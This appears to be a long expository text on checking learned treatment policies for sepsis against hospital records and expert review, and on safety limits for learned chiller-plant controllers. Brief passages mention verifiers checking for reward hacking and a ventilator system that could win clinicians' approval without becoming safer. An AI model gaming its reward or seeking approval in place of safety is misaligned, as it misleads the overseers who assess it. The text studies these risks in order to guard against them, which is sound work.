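All these estimates can fail if the recorded state leaves out how ill the patient is. In an invented example, 2,000 patients have sepsis, half of them mild cases and half severe. A drug lowers the death rate in both groups, but doctors give it mostly to the severe cases.

| | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 45 of 900 (5%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
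| Severe | 60 of 100 (60%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| All | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) | 364 of 1,000 (36.4%) |

If a program's states don't separate mild from severe patients, it can learn only from the bottom row, where the drug seems to more than triple the risk of death. It will learn to withhold the drug, and importance sampling will then make that policy look safer than it is. The records that match a no-drug policy are those of the 1,000 untreated patients, of whom 10.5 percent died, compared with 23.5 percent of all patients. Withholding the drug from everybody would actually lead to 32.5 percent dying. If the state included severity, importance sampling would give this figure, because each untreated severe patient would have a weight of 10 and each untreated mild patient a weight of 1.1.

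Past records may contain hardly any severely ill patients who went untreated, since doctors rarely withhold treatment from someone in critical condition. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) makes this point about sepsis and warns that a policy of never treating critical patients would get a misleadingly high score. The paper leaves out off-policy evaluation.

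Several studies have found implausibly high scores for policies that withhold treatment or choose it at random. In Gottesman and colleagues' test, never treating anyone seemed to outperform every other policy when scored by weighted importance sampling. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, rebuilt the AI Clinician 250 times on 20,496 admissions. The best score for giving no drugs was 92.9, compared with 90.4 for the rebuilt AI Clinician, 82.6 for choosing doses at random and 53.3 for the doctors. By their calibration, a score of 80 corresponds to a 15 percent risk of death, so if these scores were right, random doses would have saved many of the doctors' patients.

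Part of the gap comes from reporting the best of 250 noisy estimates. The doctors' score varied little, so choosing its highest value could not raise it much. Drudi and colleagues' top policy used only six heart and breathing variables and scored 97.3, which they took as evidence that these variables are especially informative. This evidence is weak, because the method also ranks random doses far above doctors. Drudi and colleagues caution that such scores do not fully establish that a policy is better than standard care.

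Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by building states from the variables most closely related to treatment and outcome, so that patients in the same state had more similar illnesses and doses. Still, the estimated value of minimal treatment did not differ significantly from that of the doctors' treatment. Their policy rejected 69.9 percent of the doctors' actions with 99 percent confidence, but that confidence level accounts only for sampling error, not for missing information about severity.

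The learned policy can have the same fault. Gottesman and colleagues found that their policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment looked better even though there was almost no data on it. In another experiment, a policy that could only decide when to put patients on a ventilator did so too often. The excess disappeared once the policy could also give fluids and vasopressors. The problem there was that the designers had given the policy too few options, not that the reward was wrong.

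### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The original AI Clinician paper plotted the scores of a policy that gave no drugs. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They rebuilt the method with one-hour steps, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In one patient, blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment.

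Jeter and colleagues blamed the evaluation, which gives almost no weight to patients who died despite treatment if the policy would have treated them differently. They also criticised the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one step, so the record may show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug. They wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as normal blood pressure.

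Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the zero-drug policy scored high because its score came only from the healthiest patients. They denied that this bias had shaped their own policy, because a policy shaped by it would mostly have recommended no drugs, and theirs recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They objected that the rebuild used a different model and a narrower group of patients. They added that the doctors in the single example had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggested unusual circumstances. They accepted that four-hour steps were coarse and said that the system was far from ready for clinical use.

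The reply is right that one chart from a different model is poor evidence about the original policy, but its defence of the score is weaker. If a method ranks giving nothing above what the doctors did, its ranking of the AI Clinician above the doctors needs independent support. The reply notes that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of the doctors' choices matched the recommended action. This shows that most recommendations had precedents, but a match rate of 5 percent per step would leave far fewer full matches than the 30 percent in the example above. The reply also reports that simulated patients who received the doctors' usual treatment died at almost exactly the real rate (22.47 percent compared with 22.5 percent), which is a good test of the model under the doctors' policy but not under the new one.

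In the original paper, deaths were also lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, had already shown that this pattern can mislead. When they plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, mortality was lowest where the gap was zero even for a random policy and a no-treatment policy. For the no-treatment policy, the gap is the dose itself, and sicker patients receive larger doses. Wang and colleagues still used the same kind of evidence in 2022.

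The reply has the better argument about the reward. It cites several trials, including the ARDSNet ventilator trial, to support the view that improving short-term readings can worsen survival. Adding blood pressure to the reward would have given the program more frequent feedback, but would not have supplied the missing information about severity or corrected the weights.

Outsiders thus found the problem after publication but before the policy had treated anyone. To address the same weaknesses, Gottesman and colleagues recommend that researchers consider only actions that doctors have often taken, stay close to current practice, and check the effective sample size. A policy that offers several acceptable treatments instead of one will also match more records. Clinicians should check whether the states contain what they would need to know, because no statistical test can prove that nothing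 important is missing. The choice of states strongly affects the resulting policy. When Gottesman and colleagues reran a 100-state clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices.

### A newer study of when to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of when doctors should add vasopressin for patients in septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine, another vasopressor. Their policy makes one yes-or-no decision each hour. Doctors' recorded decisions can match this more easily than a choice among 25 actions, but a stay of up to five days leaves many chances to differ. They trained the policy on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.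 The reward combined death in hospital with blood pressure, lactate, organ-failure score and norepinephrine dose.

The policy would have given vasopressin to 87 percent of the test patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 percent. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death were 19 percent lower when treatment matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). A check for false associations found no significant link between matching the policy and whether a death fell in an odd or even time block, which treatment should not affect.

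However, the E-value was only 1.46, which means an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it was linked to both treatment and death by a risk ratio of about that size. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly have such an effect.

The result also depended on the settings. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or when every part of the reward had the same weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. An outcome 120 hours away keeps about 30 percent of its value at 0.99 but only 0.2 percent at 0.95, so for long stays the policy trained at 0.95 in effect learns from blood pressure, lactate and the other short-term readings. Its apparently weaker link with survival is consistent with the heart-rhythm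 and ventilator trials, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a difference.

Severity can also bias a comparison in favour of treatment. Patients may start late because they have deteriorated, which makes an early start look beneficial. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, reports higher mortality among patients who received vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels, and attributes this to how ill they were rather than to the exact timing. OVISS adjusted for severity only as far as the records captured it.

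Randomised trials avoid this problem. *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study, reports that earlier trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, but those trials did not test the OVISS policy. A newer trial, VASSPR, compares hospital guidelines that start vasopressin at norepinephrine doses of 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute, according to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Its main outcome is death within 28 days. Because it tests fixed thresholds, the trial can show whether earlier treatment helps but not whether the learned policy chooses the right patients.

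### What records can rule out

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy as a ladder with six rungs. The first two are whether the decision problem makes clinical sense and whether the data can support the comparison. The third is off-policy evaluation, and the last three are stress tests, studies of the policy in use, and monitoring after adoption. OVISS reached the stress tests, but evidence on a higher rung does not replace evidence on a lower one, and its low E-value is a weakness on the second rung, which concerns the data.

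Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of off-policy estimate, along with the share of decisions that have little support in the records. Disagreement between the estimates is a finding in itself, but agreement is weaker evidence because the methods share assumptions about what the records contain. The zero-drug results suggest another easy check: scoring a no-treatment policy and a random policy alongside the candidate. If either beats the doctors by a wide margin, the method cannot be used to show that the candidate beats them.

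These methods will not reveal a harm that the reward omits if researchers evaluate the policy with the same reward. Kalimouttou and colleagues guarded against this by estimating the effect on deaths separately. Any team can do the same for a harm that its records include. Records offer little help if nobody recorded the harm, or if it would come from a treatment that doctors have almost never tried. Clinicians may still recognise such a treatment as dangerous when they inspect what the policy recommends for simulated patients.

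## Clinicians reviewing learned treatment policies before use

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, devised a way for clinicians to do this kind of inspection. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions from the same Boston database, and kept its reward for 90-day survival. They then looked for cases where the policy's advice or the model's predictions seemed surprising, and compared simulated courses of treatment with those patients' medical notes. They used only old records, so the policy affected nobody's treatment.

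### Two patients and their notes

Ji and colleagues first searched for aggressive treatments that the policy recommended but clinicians had rarely chosen. In 15 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action no more than 1 percent of the time. In one of these states, patients had mostly normal readings and a mildly raised white cell count. The clinicians' most common choice, made about a quarter of the time, was no vasopressor and 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip line open. The policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

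One patient in this state was a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. About 12 hours into her stay, scans showed signs of fluid in her lungs. By hour 20 her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both treatments, and later gave her drugs to remove fluid. She went home in good condition five days after the operation. The policy would have restarted both treatments at hour 20, which would probably have raised the risk of more fluid in her lungs.

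The researchers simulated five courses of events, called roll-outs, from that point. In two of them the patient left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, and in most she left while still on it. In practice, doctors wean patients off the drug and monitor them before discharging them. The simulated blood pressure also barely changed in the step after a dose, although the real drug takes effect within half an hour.

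A second search looked for starting states in which the model predicted far better outcomes than the real patients had. It found a man who had collapsed with pneumonia, fluid around one lung and a large mass that turned out to be advanced lung cancer. He died after he, his family and his doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment. In all five roll-outs, he was alive after 90 days on little fluid or vasopressor, although adjusting those two treatments could not have removed the tumour. Two of the roll-outs ended after only four hours.

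Ji and colleagues add that the man's doctors may already have been aiming for comfort while he was in intensive care. If so, a reward for survival alone was the wrong measure for him. The other problems came from the data and the model.

### Testing each suspicion on the whole dataset

Two odd cases prove little, so the researchers checked whether the same things happened across all the records.

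The roll-outs ended too early partly because of how the AI Clinician's designers had prepared the data. They cut each record off after 20 four-hour steps and, if the patient was still in intensive care, added an artificial final transition to survival or death. The model does not track how many steps have passed, so it cannot learn that these artificial endings happen only at step 20. If every patient stayed longer than 20 steps and all the steps looked alike, one step in 20 would lead to an ending, and the model would learn a 5 percent chance of ending at every step. About 23 percent of simulated stays would then end within the first five steps, or 20 hours, although no real stay did.

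When the AI Clinician's designers replied to their critics in 2019, they compared the average lengths of simulated and real stays. Ji and colleagues point out that the average can hide this fault. The real lengths had a bell-shaped distribution, whereas the simulated stays were most often short, and longer ones were steadily less common.

Discharge on a vasopressor was also a general pattern in the roll-outs. Among cases that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9 percent of the training records and 52.8 percent of the roll-outs ended on a vasopressor. For large doses, the figures were 2.6 and 31.2 percent. The four-hour steps may again partly explain this, because the data keep only the highest dose in each step, even if the patient came off the drug before discharge. Steps of this length are common in the field. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*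 (2026) lists several sepsis and ventilator policies that use them and that researchers have evaluated only on old records.

The aggressive doses were widespread too. In 99 of the 100 states where clinicians had least often chosen the recommended action, they usually gave no vasopressor. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100, and in 49 of those 87 the dose was large. These states accounted for 26 percent of the transitions in the training data.

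### Six survivors out of six

Only six patients in the bypass patient's state had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, 148 survived. The model recommends the rare treatment because it compares only the survival rates, 100 percent and 92 percent, without accounting for the number of patients in each group.

If the rare treatment's true death rate is $p$, the chance that six patients all survive is $(1-p)^6$. This chance falls to 5 percent when

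$$p = 1-0.05^{1/6}\approx 0.39$$

With six survivors out of six, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit for the death rate is about 39 percent, nearly five times the 8 percent seen with the common treatment. If both treatments had a death rate of 8 percent, all six patients would survive by chance about 60 percent of the time.

Choosing among many treatments makes this worse. Suppose a state has five rare treatments, each given to six patients and each with a true death rate of 16 percent, twice that of the common treatment. Each has a 35 percent chance of showing no deaths, so the chance that at least one shows none is nearly 90 percent. A program that picks the treatment with the highest observed survival rate will usually pick one of these more dangerous treatments.

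Six records were just above the AI Clinician's minimum of five. Across the 100 states, the recommended action had an average of 6.4 records, compared with 154.5 for the most common action. A different reward would not fix this. Ji and colleagues suggest keeping the policy closer to what clinicians do, but they did not retrain it.

### Sudden changes of dose

In a hazard analysis, a team lists the ways a treatment could hurt a patient and then checks whether the policy does any of them. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, identified one such danger from the AI Clinician's design. The policy uses only the patient's current state, so it could recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose, which doctors normally adjust gradually. Habli and colleagues also noted that some fluid losses are missing from the electronic record, so the policy might advise more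 fluid for a patient who any clinician could see already had too much.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) measured how often a similar policy recommended abrupt changes in norepinephrine dose. The policy's reward combined survival after 90 days with changes in lactate and organ-failure score, but had no term for abrupt dose changes. Norepinephrine has a half-life of minutes or less, so a sharp increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a sharp decrease can make blood pressure collapse. The largest change available to the policy was between no drug and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The policy recommended a change of this size at least once for 756 of 2,160 test patients (35 percent), while clinicians had made one for 57 (2.6 percent).

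The researchers made two changes. They added the latest change in dose to the state, and they added a penalty to the loss, the error that the neural network learns to reduce:

$$\lambda\,\max(|\Delta V|-0.75,\;0)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The number of patients with a maximum jump fell to 170, or 7.9 percent. The policy's estimated value fell from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for the clinicians. Both changes were made at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The figures come from the policy's recommendations for recorded patients, whose readings reflected the clinicians' doses. A patient treated by the policy might have had more jumps or fewer.

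*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) placed this work within a full hazard analysis. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and one intensive-care consultant used a variant of HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which a team goes through a process step by step and applies a fixed list of guidewords. For vasopressors, "omission" led to the hazard of giving no drug, "commission" to giving an unnecessary drug, and "late" to giving the drug after a delay. "Incorrect" covered the wrong drug, the wrong dose and a sudden change of dose. The team left out "early" because researchers still disagree about whether earlier treatment helps.

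The team worked backwards from the bedside and found 19 possible causes of a sudden change, including a kinked line, a nurse's arithmetic error, a coarse reward function, and a doctor who accepts bad advice because they trust the machine. They required the policy's sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice". The retrained policy made large jumps in 8 percent of patients, compared with 3 percent under clinicians, and the team judged that this met the requirement. But they had not set a threshold in advance, so it is unclear what result would have failed.

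### Four dangerous decisions

Festor, Jia and colleagues did a similar analysis of the AI Clinician itself in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Jia had noticed that no fixed rule stopped the policy from making obviously dangerous decisions. Clinicians on the team, including two of the AI Clinician's designers, then chose four decisions they considered unquestionably dangerous.

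The table compares how often the original policy and the clinicians in the Boston records made each decision when the patient was at risk. Blood pressure means the average pressure in the arteries, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazardous decision | Patients at risk | Clinicians' rate | Original policy |
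|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) | Lower |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Blood pressure above 95 | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) | Lower |
| No fluid | Blood pressure and central venous pressure both low | 356 of 661 (54%) | No significant difference |
| Maximum fluid dose | Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) | Lower |

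Overall, Festor and colleagues counted 21,489 hazardous decisions by clinicians and 20,079 by the original policy among 984,269 decision points. (The four counts in their table add up to 22,489, so the clinicians' total may contain an error.) They then retrained the policy, subtracting 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision, a penalty they chose by trial and error. The retrained policy still made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12 percent fewer than the clinicians but only about 6 percent fewer than the original policy.

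The new terms, which Festor and colleagues call safety constraints, only penalise the four decisions, so the policy can still make them. A fixed rule forbidding these decisions whenever the recorded readings matched would have brought the count to zero, but it would also have forbidden treatment that some patients need. For example, after certain brain haemorrhages, doctors deliberately use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal.

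For the same reason, the clinicians' 54 percent does not mean they made a mistake in half of these cases. The patients whose low blood pressure they left untreated tended to be fairly well otherwise. Some were probably dying and receiving only comfort care, although the researchers had tried to exclude such patients.

The retrained policy's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues conclude that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly, and note that the penalties themselves lower the new score. However, a score of 99.5 would mean almost nobody died, which is too optimistic an estimate to show whether the retraining harmed patients in some other way.

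Checking for the four hazards would not have caught the advice for the bypass patient. Her 848 millilitres over four hours is 212 an hour, under the 240 that counted as a maximum dose, and her recommended vasopressor dose was a fifth of the level that counted as dangerous. But a search for unusually aggressive advice would miss the first hazard in the table, a policy that leaves a patient in shock untreated, so a hospital would need both kinds of review.

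### An argument for safety, and a second team to test it

Festor and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It is meant to produce the evidence for a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. The team traces each hazard in the hospital to a requirement on the learned component, and each requirement to a test result. Festor and colleagues did not cover the parts of the method on data management and field testing.

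AMLAS was designed for programs that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it for programs that generate their own data by acting. Their version replaces the usual training and test datasets with separate plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers until the policy is finished. The verifiers use measures other than the reward, partly to look for reward hacking.

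The demonstration used a simulated delivery vehicle, so the adapted method remains untested in medicine. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2 percent of the time and averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones, which they accepted as a pass. When the verification team started the vehicle close to an obstacle, success fell to 57.6 percent and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the policy failed. The developers' pass is also doubtful, because some missions could have exceeded 20 steps despite the average of 15.9.

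For a sepsis policy, the equivalent would be for clinicians from outside the project to choose the hardest patients and set the pass marks before anyone trains the policy. The 2021 requirement on sudden dose changes would have been more convincing with a pass mark set this way.

### Finding the records that matter most

Clinicians can also review the estimate of a policy's value, but they cannot read thousands of records to do so. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, found a way to pick out the few on which the estimate depends. They measure the influence of each recorded transition $j$ as

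$$\tilde I_j=\frac{|\hat v_{-j}-\hat v|}{|\hat v|}$$

where $\hat v$ is the estimated value of the policy and $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate without that transition. An expert then looks at every transition with an influence above 5 percent, along with what happened before and after it.

They tried this on a policy for treating dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended whatever clinicians had most often done in the 50 most similar cases, and the reward depended only on the next blood pressure reading. Six of the 6,863 transitions from 346 patients passed the threshold.

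One transition had an influence of 29 percent. The patient's blood pressure seemed to plunge, but nobody gave treatment. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, and concluded that the reading was either an error or a harmless dip. In another transition, a patient deteriorated and treatment seemed to come one step late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected both records, neither transition exceeded the threshold again.

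The method suits these data faults because each error sat in a single record. It is much less useful against a bias that runs through all the records. When the data leave out severity, for example, removing any one patient barely changes the estimate, however wrong it is. Gottesman and colleagues accept that an estimate can pass their check and still fail in other ways. The list of influential records also depends on the estimator. On the same simulated cancer data, three versions of importance sampling each identified different patients as influential.

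### Reviews of sedation, insulin and ventilator policies

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) scores how closely a policy's doses match the clinicians' for each patient, and identifies the cases with the lowest scores. The score is 1 minus the average gap between recommended and recorded doses, with each gap measured as a fraction of the drug's maximum recorded dose. If a policy differed by 10 percent of the maximum for one of two drugs and 30 percent for the other throughout a stay, the score would be 0.8. The study also correlates agreement with pain and later deaths. Sicker patients receive different doses, so these correlations need the same caution as the dose comparisons for sepsis.

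*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* directly compares an insulin-dosing policy with clinicians. In 920 test patients, the average dosing error was 0.9 units for the policy and 1.97 for the clinicians. In an outside group of 649 patients, the errors were 1.90 and 2.24, so the policy's advantage shrank by about two thirds. In further phases, the policy matched or outperformed senior clinicians on dosing error, safety, effectiveness and acceptability. This review was broader than those of the sepsis policies, but the dosing error is only as reliable as the reference dose used to calculate it.

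*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system that learns how each clinician prefers to adjust a ventilator, within safety limits that are the same for everyone. In replayed patient records and expert review, its advice became more acceptable and needed fewer rounds of discussion. But acceptability is only a proxy for safety, and a system that learns its reviewers' preferences can get their approval more often without becoming safer. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence of safety.

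### When the reviewers may be wrong

Ji and colleagues chose their two patients because the cases were extreme. This is a good way to find faults, but it does not show how common they are. With randomly chosen patients, a reviewer would need to read about 300 sets of notes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one patient in a hundred. The checks on the whole dataset therefore matter more than the two cases.

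Chance can also make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose patients in a given state have a true death rate of 10 percent. A perfectly accurate model would show five survivors in five roll-outs 59 percent of the time, and some of the real patients would still die. A search for the widest gaps between prediction and outcome will tend to find the patients who died. In the lung cancer case, the stronger evidence against the model is its prediction that the patient would leave intensive care within hours.

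Hindsight is a related problem, because the reviewers read the complete notes, including what happened to each patient. They knew about the man's cancer, which his doctors diagnosed only after he was admitted. A fairer test of the advice would show reviewers only what doctors knew at the time. It could also mix the policy's doses with those of real clinicians, without labels, to measure how often reviewers reject ordinary practice.

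Reviewers will also sometimes disagree with each other. Habli and colleagues note that clinicians treat sepsis in a variety of ways and that best practice has been moving from fluids towards vasopressors. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses a model to find decisions with several defensible answers, such as those with at least four plausible treatment plans or with plausible plans at least two dose levels apart. On these decisions, a reviewer's objection may reflect only their own habits.

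Policies are hardest to review when their advice is unusual but right. Learned sepsis policies often recommend more vasopressor than clinicians gave. *Smart Imitator* reports the same tendency and defends it by citing clinical trials that suggest better outcomes with more vasopressor. But the small-sample fault also pushed the rebuilt AI Clinician towards more vasopressor, so reviewers cannot tell whether such advice is sound just because it favours a higher dose.

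Advice that looks unusual may also be close to existing guidelines. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said of the OVISS study of early vasopressin that guidelines already recommend an earlier start. In her view, the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. She also said it shows that outcomes are better with an earlier start, but an observational study that sensitive to missing data cannot establish this.

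Expert opinion about a treatment can be badly wrong. In the mid-1980s, many cardiologists would probably have rejected a policy that left extra heartbeats untreated after a heart attack, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) later showed that the drugs they preferred were killing patients. An unfamiliar dose is therefore a reason to check the evidence behind it, such as the number of patients who received it. Reviewers can object with more confidence when a model predicts something that does not happen in hospitals, such as patients routinely going home from intensive care on a vasopressor.

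## How plant engineers set limits and tests for learned controllers

Unlike the clinicians who review treatment policies, plant engineers can switch a controller on for a day, watch what it does, and switch it off again. Luo and colleagues describe such work in detail in their account of the cooling trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The trials took place on a university campus and in a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic, both of which were occupied.

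The chiller plant at each site cools water and pumps it through the building to absorb heat from the air. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move the heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside release it by evaporation. Every five minutes, the learned controller chose up to 12 settings, including the temperature of the chilled water, the flow in the second loop and the number of pumps in use.

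As with the thermostat, a reward that counts only energy use would be highest with the plant switched off and the clinic overheating, so comfort and equipment safety depended on limits outside the reward. Luo and colleagues considered penalties but found it very hard to decide how large each should be, and a controller can still accept a penalty if the savings outweigh it.

### Choosing an action within the limits

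The controller had to stay within 59 limits on actions and 24 on observations. An action limit restricts the settings the controller can choose. At one site, the chilled-water setting had to be between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C). The controller can check these limits before it sends a setting, so it never breaks them. An observation limit restricts what a sensor will read later, such as a maximum of 45 °F (7 °C) for the water leaving the plant. The controller has to predict that reading because it also depends on the weather and the number of people in the building.

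The predictions came from an ensemble of ten neural networks with the same design. Each network started from different random values and received the same records in a different order. For every candidate action, each network predicted the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 readings with limits would reach in that time.

At each step the program generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the action limits. It then kept only those that passed the test

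$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u$$

for every observation limit. Here $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions for a reading, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $u$ is the reading's upper limit, and $\alpha$, which the team set to 1, controls how cautious the test is. Suppose the limit is 45 °F. An action passes if the networks predict 44.8 °F on average with a $\sigma$ of 0.1, because the total is 44.9. An action with a lower average prediction, 44.6 °F, fails if $\sigma$ is 0.6, because the total is 45.2.

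In the cooling trials, the program usually chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use among those that had passed the test. It again added the standard deviation to the prediction, so that uncertain savings counted for less. In 5 percent of steps it instead chose at random from the same actions, favouring those that looked promising but uncertain, to collect data about them. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) explains that a controller must experiment cautiously on a live plant because a bad choice could overheat a critical facility. The engineers also have to negotiate with the facility over how long the experiments may last.

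A controller with fixed rules ran the plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the fixed rules if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or could find no permitted action. The developers and Trane could each also switch the learned controller off if its choices made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand. The building management system also checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment.

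The team did not use the networks for some decisions. Each chiller could switch on and off at most once in two hours, so turning one off required a prediction that the others could cope without it for two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore wrote rules for how many chillers to run, based on past data and what engineers considered safe, partly to reduce violations that the networks had failed to predict. The order in which the chillers took turns had effects over several weeks, and the learned controller did not set it.

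### Three months on alternate days

At each site, the two controllers alternated daily for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9 percent less energy than the ordinary one at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Engineers had tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, so the saving at a typical plant might be larger.

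Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs close to its maximum and the controller has fewer choices. The plant then also has little spare cooling to correct a mistake. Neither test lasted a full year.

The learned controller stayed within the observation limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller. The people running the buildings accepted small violations, and Luo and colleagues report no injury or damage. But a similar rate of violations is reassuring only if the limits cover what could go wrong, and the engineers found it hard to write such limits.

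### Limits that nobody could list in advance

A building manager can look at a situation and say whether it breaks a limit. The managers had never had to write down every limit beforehand in a form that a program could use. Some limits were complicated. One temperature, $t_1$, had to satisfy

$$t_1\le\min\Big(h_3,\;3+\max\big(h_1,\;\min\big(l_1,\;l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\big)\big)\Big)$$

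where the other symbols are a mixture of sensor readings and values that the manager could change. This is a limit that slides with conditions. In an invented example, $o_1$ is the outdoor temperature, and the target for the water falls from 50 °F ($l_1$) when it is 60 °F outside ($l_2$) to 44 °F ($h_1$) when it is 80 °F outside ($h_2$). At 70 °F outside, the target is 47 °F and the limit is 3 degrees higher, at 50 °F. The limit can never exceed $h_3$, say 52 °F. If someone enters one of these values wrongly, the limit moves and the program carries on as normal.

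The limits also conflicted with one another, so at some steps the program discarded every candidate. The team identified the limits responsible and worked out with Trane which ones were necessary.

They found other problems by regularly comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times, the ordinary controller had taken an action that the learned controller would also have chosen without its limits. Trane and the team relaxed those limits.

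Much of the experts' work therefore gave the learned controller more freedom. Some limits were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too. If a plant has run that way for years without trouble, the limit was probably too strict. However, loosening it may affect the two controllers differently. Fixed rules might bring the water to 45 °F on a few afternoons, whereas a learned controller that saves energy by running warmer will keep it there whenever possible. Equipment that can handle an occasional hour at some setting may not hold up for a whole season.

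### A model that ignored its own actions

Luo and colleagues also found that the predictions of early versions of the model often did not depend on the controller's actions at all. Most of the training records came from the ordinary controller, whose fixed rules had kept many settings constant. A network could predict energy use with low error from the weather and the cooling load alone, without learning anything about the settings.

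They discuss this mainly as a cause of poor performance, but it would also make the limits ineffective. If a predicted temperature does not depend on the action, every candidate action gets the same prediction, and the test passes all of them or none. The ten networks learned from the same records, so they could all have this fault and still make similar predictions, which would leave the standard deviation too small to reveal it.

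Tests built from engineers' knowledge exposed the fault. Engineers knew, for example, that running too many chillers under a light load wastes energy. The team confirmed this in records from hours with similar outdoor conditions. Two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of heat), and less at 800 tons. The team then took a recorded moment with two chillers running, changed only the number of chillers, to one, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected change, but the early models predicted no change at all.

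The team eventually had a few dozen such relationships and a large set of automatically generated tests, too many to inspect by hand. They combined the results into one score:

$$\text{score}=\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\mathbb{E}_{d}\,\frac{|\text{predicted}_{d,r}-\text{expected}_{d,r}|}{\text{norm}_{r}}\right]$$

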